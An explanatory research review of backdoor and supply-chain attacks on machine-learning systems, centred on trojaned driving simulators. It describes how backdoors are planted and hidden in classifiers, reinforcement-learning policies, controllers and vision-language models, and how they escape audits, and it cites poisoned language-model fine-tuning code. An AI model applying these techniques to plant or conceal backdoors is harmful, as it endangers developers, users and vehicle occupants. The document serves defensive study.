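The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company adds a signature checker to the model, and a valid signature hidden in the input overrides the normal output. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs will never find an input that triggers the override unless they can forge a signature. Someone who can read the model's internals might notice the checker, but still could not produce a working trigger. This result assumes only that there are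 one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

The second construction withstands an auditor who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random weights. To tell these from untampered weights, an auditor would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A version for another type of network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data.

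A simulator that only returns states could use neither method. It cannot add a signature checker to the user's model, and the user's training program normally chooses the network's random starting weights. The simulator would also have to work as malware to tamper with those weights.

### What later work changed

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the version of the 2022 result that withstands full inspection covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Other researchers had extended the result to arbitrary networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its text does not reveal which of several equivalent versions it came from, but this technique is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses a different approach to extend the idea to pre-trained image classifiers,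 which are closer to the perception models in a car.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result in one respect and weakened it in another. Even a test with unlimited computing power has little chance of detecting their backdoors. The network's first layer must compress the input with fixed random weights, and the later layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, a test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 would give about 0.1. Whoever holds the secret key can make two different inputs produce almost the same output.

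They also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Its backdoor is hard to detect but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

A reply from October 2026, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is more encouraging for defenders. It covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. The model has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for this defender to learn.

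Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of numbers. With a simple rule, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

A defender who has never seen the trigger has none of the labelled examples, and Kaneko's proof gives no method for finding them. The proof also covers labelled data rather than a simulator that responds to a policy's actions. The same reasoning probably applies to simulators, since a policy in M′ also has to learn the trigger from experience, but nobody has proved it.

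Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that query a suspect model at random points and combine the answers, so that a few corrupted outputs have little influence. The guarantees hold only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Detecting pedestrians in camera images is unlikely to fit such a pattern.

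### Why these limits do not settle whether source code can be audited

The 2022 proofs concern trained models, whose weights look random even when the trainer is honest, which makes a hidden pattern hard to detect. Source code, by contrast, is supposed to be readable, and a reviewer can ask what each part is for. The proofs also compare a backdoored model with the models an honest trainer would have produced, and no similar standard exists for a simulator's source code.

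The tampering might even be visible in code, because the second construction needs a program that generates the doctored random numbers. The bank never sees that program because it receives only the finished model. If the bank could inspect the training code and confirm that the company had used it, it might notice the unusual generator. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that clients verify the training computation and supply or certify the random numbers.

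Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) come closer to proving a limit on code audits in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender has a complete description of a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any family of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain other cryptographic tools are possible. Under those assumptions, an attacker could in principle write a program whose code hides a special case from every efficient algorithm that inspects it.

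That defender has to accept whatever program the attacker supplies, but a maintainer can reject a pull request just because nobody can understand it. An attacker who contributes to an open-source simulator therefore has to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks ordinary. No theorem here proves that reviewers will always catch such code, or that they can't.

A developer who suspects a simulator also has evidence that the bank lacks. A policy cannot learn to respond to a trigger it never encounters, so a trojaned simulator has to produce the trigger during training and penalize the policy for ignoring it. The code or data that does this must be in the developer's copy, and recordings of the training would contain examples of the trigger. The developer would still have to pick out those examples from millions of ordinary states without knowing what to look for.

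The results on trained models are more relevant when part of the simulator is itself a neural network, like the NVIDIA model that can restyle CARLA's images. They give reviewers a reason not to treat a source code review that finds nothing wrong as a check on the whole simulator. But the 2022 proofs cover classifiers rather than image generators, so they do not show that a backdoor in the NVIDIA model would be undetectable.

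## Experiments with compromised training components

Rathbun and colleagues' theorems describe a learner that finds the best possible policy, but real training usually stops short of that. To find out how often an ordinary learner picks up the backdoor, the researchers ran their attack, Daze, on nine simulated tasks and then put two of the trained policies on real robots. Two other research groups planted backdoors through different parts of the training process, one through an opponent that the policy practises against and the other through code that stores the policy's experience.

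### Daze on nine simulated tasks

Three of the tasks came from the robotics simulator MuJoCo. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged figure learns to run; in Hopper, a one-legged figure learns to hop forward; and in Reacher, an arm learns to touch a target. Four more were Atari video games, where the policy chooses from a short list of moves. Rathbun and colleagues built the last two, Intersection and Waiter, in the PyBullet simulator so they could later repeat them with real robots.

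Intersection is the closest of the nine to driving. The policy controls a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, as it approaches a crossing. A second robot comes from the right, stops for a random time, and then goes straight across or turns. The policy has to wait until the other robot has gone. Its only input is low-resolution depth images from its robot's camera, and it sets the speed of the left and right wheels. It receives 200 points for reaching the far side and smaller amounts for progress. It loses 100 points for a collision and 5 for each step spent in the crossing too early, or too close to the other robot. The attacker's chosen action is to accelerate.

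In Waiter, a larger robot called Fetch carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The attacker's action makes the robot accelerate while turning sharply left.

The main experiments used a public implementation of PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, with mostly default settings. Rathbun and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 test runs and five training runs with different random seeds.

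| Task | Attack success | Benign return with Daze | Return after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
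| Breakout | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

Attack success was 92.4–98.5% on the MuJoCo tasks and 97.6–99.9% on the Atari games. Benign return was lower than after clean training on five of the nine tasks and higher on the other four, so the tampering had no consistent effect on ordinary performance.

In Intersection, the benign return fell by about 5%. A crash forfeits the 200 points for arriving and incurs a 100-point penalty, so one additional crash in roughly 25 runs would explain the gap. This is an estimate, since the paper gives no crash rate and slow or awkward crossings could also lower the score. Scores also varied more after training with Daze (standard deviation 14.2) than after clean training (2.1). A car maker would worry about one extra crash in 25, but might blame the task or the learning algorithm unless it could compare the policy with one trained in a clean simulator.

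For robots with continuous controls, the attack success rate is the share of triggered states in which the policy's output came within a fixed tolerance of the attacker's action. The share of triggered runs that ended in a collision could be higher than a success rate of 92.3%, because a robot that accelerates in nine states out of ten will probably still hit whatever is in front of it. It could also be lower, because sometimes nothing is in the way.

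On the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an artificial marker in the policy's numerical input that no real sensor would produce. These results show that a policy can learn the hidden response, but not that it could recognise a trigger through a camera. Intersection and Waiter are better evidence that it could, because their policies had to find an object in a depth image.

### Older attacks and the effect of settings

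Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with three attacks that read and change the policy's rewards. TrojDRL alters both rewards and actions. SleeperNets alters rewards after a run ends, based on its outcome. Q-Incept uses the rewards to identify which actions led to good results. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) introduced Q-Incept in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* because earlier attacks relied on rewards far outside a task's normal range and failed when rewards were restricted to that range.

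On the Atari games, control over rewards gave the older attacks at most a small advantage. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all four games and Q-Incept at least 99.2% of the time, while TrojDRL ranged from 88.2% to 98.6%. On the MuJoCo tasks, the older attacks did much worse than Daze. SleeperNets never exceeded 7.5% success, and TrojDRL ranged from 20.3% to 65.5%. In Intersection, SleeperNets beat Daze with 99.8% success, but the benign return dropped to 158.6, which a developer would probably notice.

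The comparison on continuous controls may overstate Daze's advantage over TrojDRL and SleeperNets. Those two attacks were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them, and a better adaptation might perform well. The team left Q-Incept out of these tests because it was too hard to adapt.

Success also depended heavily on the attack's settings. Rathbun and colleagues tried 16 combinations on Hopper, and average success ranged from about 25% to 98%. It exceeded 80% for nine combinations and was about 40% or less for four. One combination also cut the benign return by about a third, from 2,085 to 1,408.

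An attacker who has already released a simulator cannot watch users' training runs and adjust these settings. Rathbun and colleagues chose values that performed well on their own tasks, so their main results are closer to a best case than to what an attacker should expect on an unfamiliar task. However, they used almost the same values for all nine tasks, which suggests that an attacker would not need to tune the attack for each user.

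The learning algorithm mattered too. With DQN, the attack's success rate ranged from 74.1% to 96.5% on two Atari games. With TD3, it was 99.5–100% on the three MuJoCo tasks, higher than with PPO. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is because TD3 learns directly from the estimated value of the next state, V(s_{t+1}). Once TD3 has learned that a period of random actions has low value, it quickly lowers its estimate of any action that leads there.

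### Two robots in a laboratory

Rathbun and colleagues then installed the Intersection and Waiter policies on a real Turtlebot and a real Fetch robot. They believe this was the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor had caused harmful behaviour in physical robots.

They made the transfer from simulation to the real world as easy as they could. The real test areas were almost the same size as the simulated ones, and flat walls kept background objects out of view. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this had little effect on the policies' performance.

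Videos show the Turtlebot crossing safely without the trigger, whether the other robot goes straight or turns. In one triggered run, the Turtlebot begins to stop, then detects the trigger and drives into the other robot. The Fetch robot normally moves slowly towards the table with the ball balanced on its plate. When the trigger is in view, it immediately turns left, hits a wall and drops the ball.

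The researchers also recorded the robots' speeds with and without the trigger. The Turtlebot accelerated forward and almost never turned when the trigger was present. The Fetch robot accelerated with or without the trigger, but turned almost exclusively left when it was present.

These demonstrations show that the backdoor can survive the move from a simulator to a physical sensor and motor, but the videos and recordings cover too few runs to calculate a hardware success rate. Although the paper's results table labels Intersection and Waiter "Real World Environments", every score in it, including the 92.3% and 93.2%, comes from simulation.

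### How far this is from a road vehicle

None of these experiments tested a road vehicle or a simulator on the scale of CARLA. The Turtlebot faced one other robot in a walled area, with no weather, pedestrians or traffic lights. Its policy trained for 2 million steps, whereas Jaeger and colleagues collected 300 million samples for their largest CARLA training run.

The difference in scale could affect the result in either direction. Longer training would give a policy more chances to encounter the trigger and learn the response, but a city street is far more cluttered than the laboratory was, which would make the trigger harder to recognise.

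Rathbun and colleagues also acted as the simulator's owner, so their code never had to pass a project's review. The experiments are good evidence that a policy can learn from a tampered simulator, but they did not test how easily tampered code could enter an established project.

A contributor may also face a technical obstacle, though nobody has tested this inference. Daze needs control over both the images a policy receives and how the simulator carries out the policy's actions. A contribution to a camera model or weather effect would normally affect only the images. The attacker would need several coordinated changes, or one change in a central part of the program, where reviewers are likely to look more closely.

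### An opponent that loses on purpose

Developers often download a pretrained agent for their own policy to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attack called SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), in which such an agent plants a backdoor in the policy using only legal moves. The agent cannot read or change the policy's observations, rewards or code.

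Most of the time the agent plays to win. Occasionally it makes a short sequence of ordinary moves that serves as the trigger, then observes the learner's response. A small neural network infers the learner's moves from changes in the game's image with more than 99.5% accuracy. If the learner responds with the moves the attacker wants, the agent deliberately starts to lose, for example by avoiding the ball in Pong. The learner then scores points, so its own reward function reinforces the response. If the learner does anything else, the agent goes back to playing well.

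Daze teaches its response by penalising the alternatives, whereas SCAB rewards the attacker's chosen moves. Neither attack touches the reward function.

Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on all 12 combinations of three two-player Atari games, two learning algorithms and two types of neural network, and averaged each result over 1,000 games. The trigger worked between 31.4% and 91.3% of the time, and less than half the time in six of the combinations. The attack's best result was in Boxing, where the learner's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of its moves on the trigger.

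Two patterns in these results are relevant to driving. Networks that can remember events beyond the last ten frames were easier to corrupt, with attack success rates of 39.0–91.3%, against 31.4–67.3% for the others. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward arrives some time after the response, so a learner with a longer memory connects the two more easily. The attack also worked better in games where the players affect each other more, such as boxing, than in games like Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the opponent's movements.

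SCAB sometimes damaged ordinary play as well. In one series of Pong experiments, the learner's score against a normal opponent fell from 18.9 without the attack to 12.2 at the highest attack rate. In Simple Push, a competitive two-agent task with continuous movement, the trigger worked 78.0–83.4% of the time, but the learner's return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7 or worse. Developers might miss such a decline if they had never trained against a clean opponent. Further training against normal opponents weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

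### What SCAB implies for simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues mention driving only as motivation, so any conclusion about simulated traffic is an inference. The closest parallel to SCAB's opponent is a contributed traffic agent, the program or learned model that controls the other cars in a simulation. Users must choose to download SCAB's opponent, whereas default traffic comes with the simulator, and people who train in it may never consider who made the traffic agents.

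Other cars can make a learner's drive easier by leaving a gap or harder by blocking a lane. A traffic agent could in principle use this influence as the Atari opponent used its ability to lose. Road traffic involves cooperation as well as competition, and Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack for teammates, in which the agent penalises its partner for failing to respond as the attacker wants. This worked 41.7–47.6% of the time in a four-player game.

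But a single simulated car influences a learner much less than an opponent in Boxing does. A driving policy typically earns most of its reward from its own progress and from obeying traffic rules, and it passes each of the other cars only briefly. The results from Pong, where players depend less on each other, may therefore be a better guide to open roads than the 91.3% from Boxing. Merging lanes and busy junctions, where drivers constantly react to one another, would probably favour the attacker more.

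The trigger in SCAB is a pattern of movement, so an attacker could present it on a real road by driving near the victim. But if other drivers produced the pattern by accident during tests, the policy might misbehave and expose the backdoor.

SCAB also needs extra code that a reviewer could find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent uses this code to track its reward and switch between behaviours, which goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. Maintainers who accepted only a model file and ran it with their own code would block the published version of the attack. If they also accepted the contributor's code, they would have to judge why a simulated driver changes its behaviour after observing the learner. This may be difficult to tell from the code alone, because harmless traffic agents also react to nearby cars.

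Downloaded models are already a recognised security problem outside simulators. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attackers have exploited some of the weaknesses in how people share these models. None of the traffic agents discussed here is known to have been attacked this way.

### A backdoor in the training library

Reinforcement-learning programs usually store recent states, actions and rewards in a component called a rollout buffer, and use this record to improve the policy. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) replaced this buffer with a malicious one. Their attack, TrojanentRL, checks the stored images for a trigger and alters the record so that the attacker's action appears to earn more reward. The user's model and main training program remain unchanged.

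The experiments trained policies on six Atari games for 80 million steps each and tested every attack on 150 games. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23.5–31.3% in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. TrojDRL also scored poorly in the last three. Both attacks manipulate training data in a similar way, so that method probably explains the weak results, rather than the attack's location in the buffer.

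The trigger could do harm even when its success rate was low. In Space Invaders, the policy took the attacker's action only 23.5% of the time, yet the trigger reduced its score by 77.9%. Someone testing for a backdoor should therefore look for any sharp loss of performance as well as for one particular action. The attack also reduced performance without the trigger in Seaquest, where the backdoored policy achieved only about 76% of the normal score, but not in Pong.

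Vyas and colleagues say that TrojanentRL survives full retraining, but they did not test this. They assume that the developer retrains with the same malicious buffer. Their reasoning is sound under that assumption, because the buffer can plant the backdoor again. It gives no reason to think that the backdoor would survive retraining with a clean buffer.

By the same reasoning, a trojaned simulator could plant the backdoor again if a developer retrained in it, even with a different network design. Two policies trained in that simulator might both carry the backdoor, so similar behavior would be little evidence that either is safe. This is also an inference, but it follows closely from how Daze works.

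The potential harm from a contributed code module would depend on the data it handles. A rollout buffer handles rewards but a simulated camera normally does not, so a malicious camera module could not use TrojanentRL's method directly. The risk is greater where a simulator calculates the reward itself, as MetaDrive does by default, or where a project supplies training code alongside its simulator, as NVIDIA does with AlpaGym. A contributor to those parts might be able to access the rewards without Daze's more indirect approach.

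### Poisoned training code since 2020

Researchers had already shown that training code could plant backdoors in other kinds of AI model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers. They altered the code that calculates the loss, a measure of the model's error that training normally reduces.

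"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that uses malicious code in the training software. During training, the code makes altered copies of the training examples and adds the error on those copies to the loss, so the model learns the attacker's task along with its proper one. The attack is "blind" because the attacker writes the code without seeing the training data, the training run or the finished model. Someone who contributes to an open-source simulator would be in much the same position.

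On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, the backdoor worked 99% of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 65.3%. In another test, a model that counted faces in photographs also learned to identify four particular people with 62% accuracy when the trigger was present. Its accuracy at counting faces hardly changed.

The closest equivalent in a driving simulator would be code that produces labelled images for a perception model. Such code could supply misleading examples without touching the user's loss calculation. It would probably be less effective in one respect, because code that only produces images cannot examine the model and would have to rely on a fixed share of altered examples or something similar. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code could examine the model during training and balance the two tasks automatically, which worked better in their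 experiments than any fixed share.

The study also found that three of the most popular repositories built on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, tested only the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number or a list. A malicious calculation that returned the right shape would have passed. These findings date from 2020, and the projects' tests may have changed since. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered manual review the only defence then in use against malicious code in such projects, and noted that a reviewer could discover this kind of backdoor by reading the source.

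*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) extended the idea to code that ordinary reviewers are less likely to see. It described attacks that arrive through a project's dependencies and use harmless-looking Python code to make a model less robust. A simulator with a Python library could inherit such code even if its maintainers carefully reviewed every pull request. The effect would differ from that of a backdoor, because a less robust model may make more mistakes without responding to any chosen trigger.

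*One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) examined random numbers, which training programs use to shuffle data and set a network's starting weights. An attacker who compromises the library that supplies these numbers could make a model perform worse or weaken its privacy and fairness. Simulators also use random numbers to vary conditions such as weather and traffic. A compromised source could plausibly change which situations a driving policy is trained on, but the paper studied machine-learning frameworks, not simulators.

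Attackers can also use compromised training components to steal data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes model code that searches for secrets in a company's data while the company fine-tunes a language model. The attacker can later use a trigger to extract the secrets from the model. Training on its own computers therefore does not necessarily protect a company from code it obtained elsewhere.

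Other recent attacks take effect when someone runs a finished model. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers malicious extensions to the software that runs models, which users might install to improve performance. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the attacker changes the code around the model but leaves its weights intact, so comparing them with the official version would reveal nothing wrong. That comparison is impossible for a policy trained in a trojaned simulator, because the developer has just created the weights and no official version exists.

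## Experiments on driving models and vehicle software

In Daze's intersection task, a small robot drove into the only other robot in a walled area. Road cars drive in much busier scenes, and their software includes controllers and sign-reading models as well as policies. Researchers have planted backdoors in all three, but none of the experiments used a full-size vehicle, and most gave the attacker more access than a contributor to a simulator would have.

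### Driving policies that react to other cars

The trigger in the SCAB experiments was a pattern of movement in a game. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, had already planted a backdoor with a similar trigger in a driving policy. The policy received the positions, speeds and headings of nearby cars and chose between five actions, such as speeding up or turning left. The attacker manipulated the training, including the rewards, so that a short sequence of movements by another car activated the backdoor. In three driving scenarios, the attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time, and performance varied by less than 3.1%. Yu and Liu knew of only one earlier backdoor study on reinforcement-learning driving, which used a particular combination of positions and speeds at a single moment as the trigger.

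Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, gave their attacker less control. Their driving policies used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of live practice. The attacker, imagined as a dishonest company that labels driving data for others, could edit this dataset but did not know the training algorithm and could not interfere with training. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data, changing actions and rewards so that a coordinated movement by two other cars would make the policy turn sharply left or brake suddenly.

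They tested the policies in MetaDrive on three levels of map and recorded how often the car failed to complete its trip safely. Each figure below is an average over 100 drives, and the ranges cover three different triggers. The attacker's action was the left turn.

| Map | Clean policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
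| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

These are failure rates for whole trips, not attack success rates. On the harder maps, some of the failures would have happened without the trigger. Another table in the paper swaps some of the medium and hard results, so the comparison between those two levels is less reliable than the overall effect.

The attack's effect depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The table shows results for COptiDICE, which Chen and colleagues chose because it had performed best on MetaDrive tasks in earlier work. With a second algorithm, BCQ, the clean policy never failed on the hard map, but the backdoored one failed on 37% of drives even without the trigger, which a developer with a clean policy for comparison would have noticed. With behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, the trigger made the car stray much further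 from a clean policy's path on the hard map but did not make it fail more often (31% of drives with the trigger, 35% without). Policies trained with algorithms designed for safer driving still failed on 65–92% of triggered drives.

Chen and colleagues describe their policies as end-to-end, but the policies received a list of 259 numbers from MetaDrive, including distances to surrounding objects, rather than camera images. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to respond to a pattern of traffic given accurate measurements of that traffic. On a real road, a lorry might hide one of the cars, or the sensors might misjudge that car's distance.

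To estimate how often ordinary traffic would set off the backdoor by accident, Chen and colleagues searched 50,000 records of American traffic from 2005 and 2006 for their three triggers. The most common trigger accounted for 0.13% of the times one car passed another. They consider this rare, but a fleet of test cars on busy roads would probably encounter it before long.

Policies trained with a crude version of the attack also reacted to movements that only resembled the trigger, and failed on 78–100% of drives with such movements. A refined version reduced the failure rate to 13% or less. Tests with widely varied traffic are therefore more likely to expose the crude version than the refined one.

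When the researchers cleaned the data by smoothing out abrupt changes in the recorded actions before training, failures with the braking backdoor fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%. The left-turn backdoor still caused a failure on every drive.

### Cruise control and lane keeping

Many of the controllers that carry out a planner's chosen path are short formulas rather than neural networks. A common type, PID, calculates its command from an error *e*, such as the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car in front:

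command = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of past errors) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

Engineers can choose the three constants K_p, K_i and K_d from recorded driving data. In *BADControl*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed that an attacker who alters some of these recordings can plant a backdoor in the resulting controller. They also attacked LQR, a type of controller that uses more measurements, such as the relative speed of the two cars.

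The altered controller drives normally but overreacts to disturbances that repeat at a certain rhythm. Engineers measure this weakness with a quantity called the H∞ norm:

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of |G(ω)| over all frequencies ω

where |G(ω)| is the factor by which the controlled car amplifies a disturbance of frequency ω. Burbano and colleagues changed the data to make this maximum as large as possible while keeping the controller stable in ordinary driving.

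In CARLA tests of the attack on adaptive cruise control at motorway speeds, the attacker's car repeatedly sped up and slowed down, an innocent car behind it did the same, and the victim hit the innocent car. The reported 100% crash rate applies only when the attacker accelerated and braked fairly hard, at 3.5–5 m/s². With gentler driving, at up to 3 m/s², the crash rate was 33% for the PID controller and 78% for the LQR controller. Clean controllers never crashed.

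In the lane-keeping experiment, 62% of the backdoored car's width crossed the lane marking at the worst moment with a PID controller, or about 1.3 metres for the simulated car. With an LQR controller, the figure was 43%. The car with a clean controller scored 0% by design, because the researchers first found the weakest disturbance that made it touch the marking, then applied the same disturbance to the backdoored car. A stronger disturbance would have pushed the clean car over the line too. The comparison is still fair evidence that the backdoor made the car much more sensitive to disturbances.

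The team repeated a simpler version of the cruise-control test with two small robots travelling at 1 m/s. The backdoored robot crashed in 50% of the runs with the gentlest manoeuvre and in all runs with two stronger ones, while the clean robot never crashed. The researchers installed the backdoored controller themselves, so the test shows that the backdoor works on hardware but not that an attacker could install it.

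A backdoor in a PID controller should be easier to find than one in a neural network, because the controller has only three constants. An engineer with a good model of the car can calculate |G(ω)| at every frequency and look for an unexpected peak. An automated search for dangerous manoeuvres, however, almost never exposed this backdoor.

Burbano and colleagues also tested regularisation, a standard precaution that discourages extreme values during tuning. In cruise control, it cut the PID controller's largest amplification from about 1.5 times to 1.1 times, but left the LQR controller's at about five times. They therefore designed a tuning method for LQR that provably keeps ‖G‖∞ below a chosen limit, provided the attacker changes no single value in the data by more than an amount the engineer has set in advance.

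### Models that read signs and scenes

Some developers use vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to make high-level driving decisions. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in two of these models. They assumed the attacker was the company that supplied the model, with full control over its weights and training. When an everyday object chosen as the trigger came into view, the model recommended sudden braking or acceleration.

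The researchers used an image editor to add the trigger object to 1,000 photographs from real drives. The models gave the dangerous advice for 57–90% of the edited photographs, depending on the model, the object and the action, and for at most 3.7% of the unedited originals. On a smaller set of photographs that really contained the objects, the attack succeeded against the more vulnerable model 65–92% of the time.

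The paper does not report how often a clean model gives the same dangerous advice. It compares clean and backdoored models only on two general tests of image understanding, where their scores differed by less than half a percentage point. No model drove a car, even in simulation, so the results measure bad advice rather than crashes. In a car, a separate planning program would have to turn that advice into movement, and might reject it.

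Ni and colleagues also found that further training on 3,000 ordinary driving images could reduce one backdoor's success rate to almost zero. They doubt that a company relying on an outside supplier would do this, since it takes about as much effort as adapting a clean model. But many developers adapt such models to their own cars anyway, and might remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, attacked a SuperNet, a large network that contains up to 10¹⁹ smaller ones with shared weights. A device can switch between these subnetworks as conditions change. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a car uses a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. VillainNet plants a backdoor that works in one chosen subnetwork and stays almost inactive in the rest, so the car might misread a sign only in a storm.

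The attacker needs access to the SuperNet, control over how it trains, and knowledge of how the car chooses between subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest an attacker could get these by publishing a poisoned pretrained model, working inside the company, or infecting its training servers.

The researchers tested two SuperNets on two still-image datasets, one of German traffic signs and one of everyday objects and animals. On the traffic signs, the attack success rate in the chosen subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%. Accuracy on normal signs was about 94–96%, compared with an average of 96.0% for subnetworks of a clean model. In that clean model, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 3% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

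The researchers tested the attack only on image classifiers, without a vehicle or a driving simulator. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, goes much further, claiming that the attack gives hackers control of a vehicle and would let them threaten to crash a taxi with passengers inside. A misread sign could lead to a dangerous decision, but it would not let anyone steer the car.

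Georgia Tech also calls the extra work of finding the backdoor infeasible. Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would have to test an average of 66 subnetworks before finding an affected one, with a range of 15 to 250 depending on the version of the attack. Sixty-six tests are expensive, but a car maker could run them. A defender who knows which subnetworks the car uses could start with those. However, the estimate assumes that each test would detect a backdoor in an affected subnetwork, and the researchers counted affected subnetworks by showing them the trigger. A defender who has never seen the trigger would need a reliable way to detect the backdoor without it.

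### Stolen keys on a small vehicle

The attacks described so far all alter what a model or controller has learned, but malicious software can also endanger a vehicle without touching its training. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, using a QCar2, a small research vehicle with a camera. The vehicle ran on ROS 2, a widely used system that passes messages between a robot's programs. The security features of ROS 2 give each program a digital key and shut out programs without a valid one.

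The victim installed a tampered copy of the official security tools, which sent newly created keys to the attacker. The attacker also had a computer on the vehicle's private network, but it could not see the protected message channels before the theft. With the stolen keys, it joined the network as a trusted participant and sent false commands and false sightings of stop signs.

The vehicle normally drove a short route with four stop signs. False messages made it brake on a clear path, accelerate into a crash, turn off its route, stop too early, and run a stop sign. Sakib and colleagues tested each kind of false message in a separate trial but report no success rates, so the trials show that these outcomes are possible on this vehicle, but not how reliably an attacker could produce them.

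The driving software worked as designed. Retraining it or testing it for backdoors would not have prevented the attacks, because they exploited the lack of limits on who could send it messages. The researchers recommend checking that packages are genuine before installing them and having each program reject messages with physically implausible values. The second measure would catch only some of these attacks, since a message reporting a stop sign five metres away is physically plausible.

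### What a simulator contributor could reproduce

A contributor's code runs inside the simulator on the developer's computer. It can influence what the simulator returns, but it normally cannot control the developer's model, training program or vehicle. The table compares this access with the attacker's access in each experiment.

| Study | Access the attacker had | Closest equivalent through a simulator |
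|---|---|---|
| Yu and Liu | The training process, including rewards | Altered traffic and its consequences, plus rewards if the simulator calculates them |
| Chen and colleagues | The recorded training data | Altered recordings, if the simulator produces them |
| Burbano and colleagues | The tuning data and knowledge of the tuning method | False measurements while an engineer tunes the controller |
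| Ni and colleagues | The whole model | None without access to the model or the text it trains on |
| Oygenblik and colleagues | The whole model and its training | Altered images or labels, with a much less selective backdoor |
| Sakib and colleagues | A package on the victim's computer and a machine on the vehicle's network | Theft of keys, but not a place on the network |

The finding most likely to apply to trojaned simulators is that a driving policy can be backdoored to react to other cars' movements. The simulator already controls the surrounding traffic, so it could show the trigger without altering any camera image. It would also have to train the policy to respond to the trigger. Chen and colleagues claim that poisoning has the same effect whether a policy learns from recordings or from live practice, but all their experiments used recordings.

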